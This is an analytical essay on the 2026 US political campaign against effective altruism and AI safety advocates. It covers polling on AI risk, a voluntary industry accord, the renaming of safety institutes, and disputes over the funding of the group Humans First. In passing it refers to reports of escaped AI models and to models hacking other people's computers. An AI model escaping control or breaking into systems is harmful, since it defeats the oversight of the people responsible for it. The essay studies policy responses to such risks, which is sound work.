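On Monday 14 September Trump wrote six posts about AI safety fears. He called the fear that AI would destroy the world a hoax, "even wilder" than the Russia investigation or the "Global Warming Scam", and wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that could bankrupt them (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). He accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, while Democrats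 called on Congress to act.

The same day, an account in the name of the Pentagon's chief technology officer posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that a "pretty dystopian" ideology lay behind both effective altruism and the calls for AI safety. David Sacks said that organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation.

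The attacks continued for at least another week. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described officials using internet memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy. On 21 September Trump again said that robots would not be attacking anyone, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). That week a memo about the movement, written by an outside political adviser to Trump, began to circulate in the White House.

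The Pentagon, Sacks and the outside adviser each contributed to the attacks on effective altruism, which no single office seems to have run. Trump's attacks on Amodei gave all three a common target.

### What did officials object to?

Only some of the administration's arguments depended on who was giving the warning. Trump said the danger was imaginary, which is a claim about AI rather than about the movement. Officials also argued that the movement's view of AI safety would let China overtake the United States. That argument is about the consequences of slowing down, so someone could accept it and still think AI is dangerous. Forlini adds that the administration feared for the stock market, which depended heavily on AI companies.

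The memo was much closer to pure stigma. Maria Curi and Marc Caputo obtained it for Axios and described it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (2026). The memo accuses effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". It also mentions abortion, veganism, civil rights for "digital minds" and Sam Bankman-Fried. None of these bears on whether a company can stop its models from breaking into other people's computers, even if a reader might reasonably dislike them all.

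Some of the memo's charges describe the movement fairly. Many members give to people in poor countries, care about farmed animals and give weight to the interests of future people. A voter who rejects those priorities has a reason not to let effective altruists write the federal budget, but not a reason to reject a test of whether a model will obey its operators. The memo ties few of these beliefs to Amodei personally and instead traces his family and professional connections, which it calls "The Anthropic knot".

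Trump's allies chose Amodei as the face of the warnings, although Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also called for a slower pace. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Amodei's politics and focus on safety made him an easy foil. Anthropic had also fallen out badly with the administration earlier in the year, and one senior official recalled staff advising against a meeting with Trump because "Dario's a little too weird". Musk, by contrast, had spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024, and he sat beside Trump at a White House lunch two weeks after endorsing a slowdown.

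The hostility therefore depended on the messenger, but Trump rejected a slowdown even when Musk and several other powerful executives asked for one. As the first section explained, a claim that fails only because people dislike its advocates should do better when someone else makes it. This one did no better, which suggests that Trump objected to slowing down itself. The comparison is imperfect, since Musk had followed Amodei's lead and Trump may have regarded the idea as Amodei's whoever repeated it.

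### Defenders and left-wing critics

Effective altruists had few prominent defenders. Anthropic had the most at stake of any company, but it had been playing down its connection with the movement since at least 2025, so it had little reason to defend it. Members whom AFP interviewed at a conference argued that the movement had taken up a serious problem before other people would.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, members debated whether this was the movement's worst publicity crisis. One commenter in *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)* compared visits to the movement's Wikipedia page and found that interest seemed lower than during OpenAI's board crisis, and much lower than after the collapse of FTX. Another objected that partisans stirred up by Trump wouldn't read the Wikipedia entry first. The objection is fair, but page views are one of the few signs of how many people the label reached, and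 they suggest that fewer people learned it from the campaign than coverage in the political press would imply.

Trump's hostility did not make effective altruism a popular cause on the left either. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) joked that the administration was hostile to "both effectiveness and altruism", but also argued that rich people in Silicon Valley had embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth and building an oligarchy. A Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and that its claims about AI safety were "bullshit", though the donor had money in an AI company and so had a financial reason to hope those claims were wrong.

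### What the polls found

Several polls that autumn give a rough idea of opinion about AI in each party. Politico asked more than 2,000 adults how likely advanced AI was to destroy humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 17% were "almost certain" AI could wipe everyone out, with no difference between 2024 Trump and Harris voters. Only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt.

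*Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 15 and 16 September, just after Trump's posts. It gives a margin of error of four points but does not name the pollster, so readers cannot judge the results by the firm's record. One question was "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?", with safety and innovation as the choices.

In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a poll conducted with the *Washington Post* and Ipsos. The poll asked adults on Ipsos's standing panel how great the risk was that AI's growth would lead to various outcomes, including human extinction.

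| Poll | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, published 16 September, in Landymore | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters |
| The same poll | AI is advanced enough that development should pause | 48% | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters |
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | Safety matters more than innovation | 76% | 80% | 73% |
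| The same poll | Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 19% | 4% | 40% |
| ABC News, published 21 October | High risk of human extinction | 33% | 40% | 24% |
| The same poll | AI is bad for society | 57% | 63% | 47% |

Another October poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

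The mid-September survey is the best evidence that Trump's posts did not immediately persuade his own party. Among Republicans, 77% approved of the job he was doing as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, while 42% were not sure and 18% disapproved. They had heard, or could easily have heard, that Trump thought the danger was a hoax, yet 73% still put safety first. However, safety was an easy answer to choose because the question did not ask what people would give up for it.

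Worry about AI doesn't necessarily affect how people vote. In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last among 13 issues they cared about (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). A new organisation started by Alex Bores, the New York legislator who lost his race for Congress, commissioned the poll. The low ranking is more believable because the organisation had an interest in showing that voters care about AI.

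### Why before and after cannot isolate the label

Forlini suggests that hostility to AI grew after the administration began its campaign, and cites the Politico poll. But Politico published the results two days after Trump's posts, so many respondents had probably answered before them. The poll is better evidence of how alarmed Americans were when the attacks began.

Even perfect polling, with the same question before and after 14 September, would not isolate the effect of the label. Hubinger's statement, Amodei's essay, the reports of escaped models and the attacks on effective altruism all reached the public within weeks of each other. As a hypothetical example, suppose the warnings and incidents made an extra 9% of Americans worried, and the attacks reassured 6%. A pollster would find worry up by three points and might conclude that the attacks had backfired, even though they had reduced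 worry by six points.

Comparing the parties helps a little, because everyone heard the warnings but Republicans were more likely to believe Trump. In 2024 Rethink Priorities found that Republicans and Democrats rated the importance of AI risk about equally. In Politico's September poll, Harris voters were ten points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk, and by October Democrats were 16 points more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction. We would expect a widening gap like this if Republicans had begun to follow their leaders.

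But the questions were different. People who think a risk is moderate may not call it high, and Republicans may use the two words differently from Democrats. Trump voters and Republicans are also not quite the same people. In September, though, the same share of each party was "almost certain" AI could wipe everyone out. Republicans were not then avoiding the strongest answers, which makes a real change more plausible. The October gap could still have come partly from Democrats who grew more worried because Trump told them not to worry.

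Most Republicans still took some warnings about AI seriously. In October, 73% of Americans, including majorities in both parties, saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems. Hacking had been in the news for weeks, and a cue from a president probably has less influence on people's views of something they have watched happen than on their views of extinction.

If Republicans did change their views, we could not say whether effective altruism had anything to do with it, because they had also heard Trump call the danger a hoax and heard that China would win if America slowed down. To measure the label's effect, a pollster would have to attach it at random, as in the experiments described earlier. The reported autumn polls asked about AI, its risks and Trump's policy. They do not show how many people had learned what effective altruism was, or whether it changed their minds.

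### What Washington did next

The administration had settled on voluntary measures well before it attacked the movement. In June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for testing the most advanced models and giving the government early access to them. The same week Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far but predicted it would struggle. In mid-September AFP described Congress as deadlocked on AI. People had predicted that deadlock in June, so the September campaign should not be blamed for it.

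After the campaign began, the administration took a small step in line with the warnings. During Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump played this down, saying he hadn't wanted to do anything because America was leading. The agreement suggests that the administration did not regard AI accidents purely as a hoax, although fear of Chinese cyberattacks could also explain it.

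On 29 September executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's board to review the auditors' reports. The accord said it might "make sense to codify these steps" in law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would oversee it.

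Outside audits had been part of the AI safety agenda for years. California's SB 1047, which opponents had attacked as an effective altruist bill, would have required them. Fifteen days after Trump called the danger a hoax, he signed a document that asked companies to arrange outside audits voluntarily. Amodei, the main target of the campaign against effective altruism, also signed it.

But the companies gave up little. Some had already promised or adopted several of the steps, and no law required them to keep their promises. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society said that only legal liability and regulation, along with an end to the race between companies, would reduce the risks. Earlier that day, Trump had promised never to "stifle" the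 technology.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump. Both could accept the same text because it left open whether laws would follow. Basu sees the accord as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. On that reading, the administration had a reason to act that did not depend on its opinion of the people who had predicted those failures.

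On 4 October Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was to lead it with three other officials. Trump said the force would keep America ahead and protect American lives, but The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that he had not given it specific powers or described any oversight. The announcement shows that the White House wanted to be seen managing AI, but we can't infer much from it about whether the administration would restrain anybody.

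#### The midterms and the winter

After the November elections, the Center for AI Safety titled an issue of its AI Safety Newsletter (2026) "US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation". The centre campaigns for such regulation, so this is a friendly reading of the results. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that any candidate won because of AI. Voters in the Bores poll had ranked AI last, and only 37% of likely voters in the mid-September survey approved of Trump's performance as president, which would have helped his opponents whatever their views on AI. The safer conclusion is that supporting AI rules did not stop candidates from winning, even after officials had spent two months linking those rules to a movement they called un-American.

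Amodei asked for much more than the accord in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed that Congress require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

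Sacks had made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025, almost a year before the Pentagon's slogan. He did not need the label to oppose the plan, and presumably would have opposed it even if Amodei had no ties to effective altruism.

Few Republican legislators visibly changed sides. Johnson's support for Trump mattered because, as Speaker, he largely controls which bills reach the House floor. But no Republican sponsor of AI rules seems to have publicly withdrawn support for them because of the movement. Curi and Caputo still described AI safety as a bipartisan issue ten days after the Pentagon's post. Obernolte's draft shows that a Republican could work with a Democrat on the subject before the campaign, though not that others felt as free to do so afterwards.

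### Who was listening?

Curi and Caputo write that the memo's author had Trump in mind, so Trump may have been the campaign's most important audience. He had rejected a slowdown more than a week before the memo appeared and did not need persuading on that point. If the memo was meant to turn him against Amodei, it did not stop him from signing the accord with Amodei days later and praising the executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

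The White House was attacking Anthropic weeks before the company sold shares to the public, which gave investors reason to pay attention. Anthropic itself had warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus. Its shares nonetheless began trading in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That was below the $2 trillion reportedly envisaged in the prospectus, but nobody has shown that the attacks caused the difference.

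The campaign probably had the most effect on committed Republicans who follow politics closely. They were the most likely to see the memes and hear the officials, and the October polls are consistent with some of them having become less worried about extinction. Any such effect on the public as a whole was too small to stop majorities from saying that AI is bad for society and is being developed too fast.

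We know least about congressional staff, who were more likely than most voters to recognise the label. Polls and votes would not show whether an aide stopped answering a safety group's emails in September or advised a member not to sign on to Obernolte's bill.

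## Do renaming, distancing and wider coalitions help?

People whose cause has a bad reputation can rename it, deny belonging to the movement behind it, or look for allies who are clearly outside that movement. Supporters of molecular nanotechnology and AI safety have tried all three.

### New names

Foresight began looking for a new name for nanotechnology because scientists were taking over the word. In March 1998 Christine Peterson complained in its newsletter that "wannabes looking for funding" were picking it up, and predicted that Foresight's supporters would "probably have to keep migrating" to other terms. Granqvist and Laurila found that by January 1999 the newsletter was promoting a "memetic strategy", in which members were to avoid the word when they talked to researchers, officials and the public, and then report how well this had worked.

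After the national programme left Drexler's circle out, Foresight also had to repair its reputation. Peterson and Drexler both argued that it had to say less about self-replication to be taken seriously. In October 2005 it announced a "New Foresight", which would pay more attention to near-term uses of nanotechnology. But self-replication was the reason for the warning about grey goo, so Foresight was playing down its own risk agenda to get a hearing for the technology.

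Drexler later called his proposal "atomically precise manufacturing", and in the second half of the 2010s the US Department of Energy funded a small programme under that name. The programme included work on better microscopes for patterning silicon atom by atom. David Forrest, the engineer who managed it, had been part of Drexler's circle since the 1980s. The new name probably made the grants easier to defend, but the researchers were also proposing nearer-term and more modest goals than assemblers. The department funded the work to save energy in manufacturing, not to prepare for runaway machines.

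One of the best-known name changes in AI safety came in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, so the change looked like a gesture to Washington. The institute still went on studying loss of control, and five months later it launched the Alignment Project. Bias, which Kyle publicly dropped, mattered more to AI ethics researchers than to effective altruists.

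Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre kept its voluntary agreements to test companies' models, and Paul Christiano kept his job. It also began assessing Chinese models, which suited the administration. The new name may have kept Lutnick from closing the institute, but he may also have wanted the testing all along and disliked only the word "safety".

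Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, as it was moving from one main donor to several, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk. Earlier that month David Sacks had accused it of spending "propaganda money" to frighten people about AI, Fortune (2025) reported. As evidence he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that the poll is almost no evidence of one donor's influence. Sacks's attack did not cause the name change, because an organisation can hardly prepare a new name in a couple of weeks, but years of earlier criticism may have contributed.

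The new name did not confuse opponents, who wrote "Coefficient Giving" and added that the money was Dustin Moskovitz's. The name also can't explain how much other donors gave the organization in 2025, because the organization used its old name for most of that year.

Lutnick's name change may have offered more protection than the others, because the people who objected to the old name chose the new one. Supporters don't get that protection when they rename themselves.

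### Denying membership

Anthropic's leaders have tried to drop the "effective altruism" label without replacing it. In a March 2025 *Wired* interview, Daniela Amodei said she did not identify with the term and thought it was rather outdated. Effective altruists were among the first to object, complaining on the movement's forum that the company was not being candid. They pointed to her marriage to Holden Karnofsky and her brother's early membership of Giving What We Can.

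Hostile writers ignored the denial or treated it as a trick. An essay in Pirate Wires (2026) said that many effective altruists had renounced the name after FTX, "but the ideas endure", and that Anthropic was founded on the movement's principles. Torres, writing from the left, also dismissed the distinction. News reporters such as Scribner were more careful and reported both the denial and the connections.

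A person can honestly reject a movement's label and still keep its friends, its donors and most of its opinions. Saying which of those opinions they reject would be more informative. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has done this in *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay arguing that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful machines. He clearly disagrees with some effective altruists, but critics still call his centre an effective altruist organisation because Open Philanthropy's grants to it are on record.

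Amy Kremer now chairs Humans First, which campaigns for AI rules among conservatives, and her critics were asking who had set it up. She was an early leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and helped to organise the rally in Washington that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Nobody seriously suspects her of being an effective altruist, and she told Transformer, in *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, that until recently she "didn't even know" what effective altruism was. But her own beliefs don't show who set up the organisation.

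### Allies from left and right

The Future of Life Institute had been gathering unlikely allies since at least October 2025, when it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster; and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. No government has adopted such a ban, but the demand was so large that we can infer little from its failure about whether the signatories helped.

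Bannon and Beck also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article in the conservative newsletter The Dossier, reported that about 90 political and civic leaders had met at a New Orleans hotel to work on it. The organisations behind the declaration included a teachers' union, the actors' union, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. The Future of Life Institute and Pause AI appeared openly in the same list. Ben Cumming, who runs communications at the institute, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that on no other issue were Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing".

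They were not all worried about the same thing, however. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that campaigners should begin with those everyday worries. It acknowledges that the movement has long feared this would leave extinction risk out of any resulting law. Alexander McCoy, who then led the left wing of Humans First, replied that people who talk about their present problems may still "believe in Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

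A protest that July in Kenilworth, New Jersey, suggests the fear is reasonable. More than 30 people, both Republicans and Democrats, marched against a planned data centre. Humans First was a co-host, but none of the protesters Transformer interviewed seemed to know much about it beyond the name. They were there to stop the data centre from being built, which might slow AI development very slightly but would not help anyone control a model.

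### How Humans First began

Joe Allen, who worked on Bannon's programme *War Room*, says he began discussing the idea with Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety in the summer of 2025. Zhang and a colleague incorporated the group in January 2026, and the centre gave it a loan. The group launched in March as a non-partisan movement with separate organisers for the left and the right.

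That arrangement lasted about a month. In April Humans First became a purely conservative group under Kremer, and the left wing began forming its own organisation. Kremer said that the two sides used different language and that their supporters would not trust a joint group. Transformer thinks accusations about effective altruism also contributed significantly to the split. Allen, who had wanted to avoid party politics, left.

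On 18 May more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models before release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) quotes their complaint about "unelected elites" who experiment on the public. Their argument did not draw on longtermism. Fortune (2026) reported that technology billionaires persuaded Trump later that week to back off an executive order on AI. The order he signed in June made testing voluntary, so the letter's main request was not met.

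Many conservative voters were already receptive to concerns about AI. A poll for the Future of Life Institute found that 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release, and in a 2025 Pew survey Republicans were about as likely as Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI (50% and 51%). Humans First could therefore claim to speak for many Republicans, but it could hardly have created their concern in a few months. The group had less success with those in power. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) quoted a source who said in August that nobody in the group had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House".

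New allies also bring their own aims. In October, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) described the group's "America First AI Policy". Many effective altruists support export controls on chips, but visa restrictions are awkward for AI safety because the field recruits researchers from all over the world.

### The charge that it was a front

On the day of the May letter, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Kremer was the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had launched. The Dossier had already called Humans First a fake grassroots movement, and Sacks repeated the accusation. The Examiner also quoted a claim by the Bull Moose Project, an America First group, that effective altruists hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover".

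A hidden sponsor gives people reasons for distrust beyond stigma by association. A conservative who joins a group because other conservatives seem to have started it has good reason to want to know who really did. So does a senator who takes a crowded town hall as a sign of what voters want, since donors may have paid to assemble the crowd. Hiding a sponsor is also evidence that the organisers aren't fully candid, so listeners can reasonably trust them less on claims that are hard to check. Exposing the sponsor can also hurt allies who did nothing wrong. Bannon had worried about transhumanism for years, and even The Dossier thought his scepticism about AI might be genuine, but the group's origins let critics present people like him as dupes.

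In October, Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026) extended the charge to AI researchers. The article, published in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper that Sacks once edited, describes a "premeditated effort" to win public support for slowing AI. Its main example is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter in which employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Wang also links one of the organisers to Anthropic through a donation to a committee funded by Public First. In June, however, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given nothing after its initial $20 million.

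The table compares the main claims, and Kremer's reply, with what is known.

| Claim | What the record supports |
|---|---|
| Washington Examiner: Humans First grew out of a Center for AI Safety project | Correct. The centre's staff incorporated it and the centre lent it money. |
| Kremer: it took no money from Moskovitz and had been spun out before she joined | It was a separate legal body from January, and nobody has shown a direct gift. But it still owed money that summer to a centre his foundation had funded. |
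| The Dossier: the founders concealed their role | Partly correct. The website left them out, but in March an organiser told Spitfire News, when asked, that the centre had incubated the group. |
| Wang: groups with ties to effective altruism supported *Pacing the Frontier* | Correct, and the letter's organisers named both groups. |
| Wang: Public First is "primarily funded" by Anthropic | Wrong by June 2026, when Anthropic's share was about a quarter. |
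| Wang: the movement planned the campaign in advance | Not shown. The evidence is jobs, donations and acquaintances. |

Kremer also said that Moskovitz had given the Center for AI Safety nothing for several years. That is an exaggeration. Transformer, which gets most of its own money from Moskovitz's foundation, counts more than $10.5 million from the foundation to the center between November 2022 and early 2024. Kremer would not say how large the loan was, and Humans First did not answer when Transformer asked about other funders.

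Wang's case for a hidden plan depends on long chains of contacts. Page Hedley, an organiser of the July letter, opened an account on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2015 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund, but FTX collapsed more than a year before Hedley joined Longview. Wang also notes that Anthropic ranks high among the contributors to Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, two representatives who introduced AI bills in July. Companies cannot legally give directly to federal candidates, so such rankings add up donations from employees and political committees. Obernolte had already published a draft AI bill in June, before the incident at Hugging Face that supposedly gave the campaign its opportunity.

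The signatories are another problem for Wang's account. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and senior people at Google DeepMind. Effective altruists may well have organised the letter, but that doesn't explain why people at competing companies signed it.

Opponents of AI rules also present themselves differently to different voters. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, written for the investigative website Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online advertising campaigns. One advertisement praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, supported both candidates through affiliates. Voters expect this from political committees, but safety groups lose more credibility if they are caught doing it,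 because they ask people to believe technical claims that few outsiders can check.

The conservative press had other objections to Humans First. The Daily Wire pointed out that one organiser had spent years in the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. Progressives in New Jersey worried that they would be marching with Kremer's supporters. A coalition of left and right can keep a cause from being seen as one movement's property, but it also links each side to people who may embarrass it.

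### Open sponsorship

Other groups have appealed to conservatives openly, so opponents could attack their efforts but had no hidden involvement to expose. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The Future of Life Institute put its own name on a campaign of up to $8 million in five states (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). A representative of the institute also signed the May letter to Trump under his own name, according to The Decoder.

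In the *Nature* experiment, the endorsement did the most harm among Trump supporters who had not expected it, which gives some reason to think that surprise matters. A political endorsement is different from a loan, but readers of The Dossier also learned of an association they had not suspected.

Openness about funding doesn't prevent attacks, and can make them easier. Wang found some of Encode's donors on Encode's own website. The research group Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more on its *Funders* page, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and any critic can copy that figure. A conservative who reads such a page may refuse to work with the group. But the same person would probably leave a secretly funded group after finding out who funded it, and could then tell reporters about the secrecy.

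Some supporters of AI safety, including Williams, want effective altruists to go further and give up leadership. New leaders with their own money could refuse a donor's wishes, which disclosure alone doesn't let a dependent group do. But Williams made the case in *AI Frontiers*, a magazine run by the Center for AI Safety, which also started Humans First. A suspicious conservative might therefore see the proposal as another rebranding.

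Looking at who hires the staff and who funds the group would make it easier to judge whether the founders had really given up control. Humans First looks fairly independent in its hiring. Kremer's new team came largely from Trump's campaigns and the wider MAGA movement, the group turned to data centres, and the original plan for a non-partisan movement collapsed. The group looks less independent financially, at least until it repays the loan.

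The best approach, on the poor evidence available, is to find allies who have their own reasons to worry about AI, tell them who is paying, and let them make decisions the original movement dislikes. Humans First failed to get mandatory testing, but openly sponsored groups failed too, and a White House committed to light regulation might have refused any group. Nobody has compared two similar groups that differed only in how much they disclosed. A researcher could test the effect of disclosure cheaply by showing conservative voters or congressional staff the same letter, naming the sponsor to some at the start and to others only after they had decided whether to support it.
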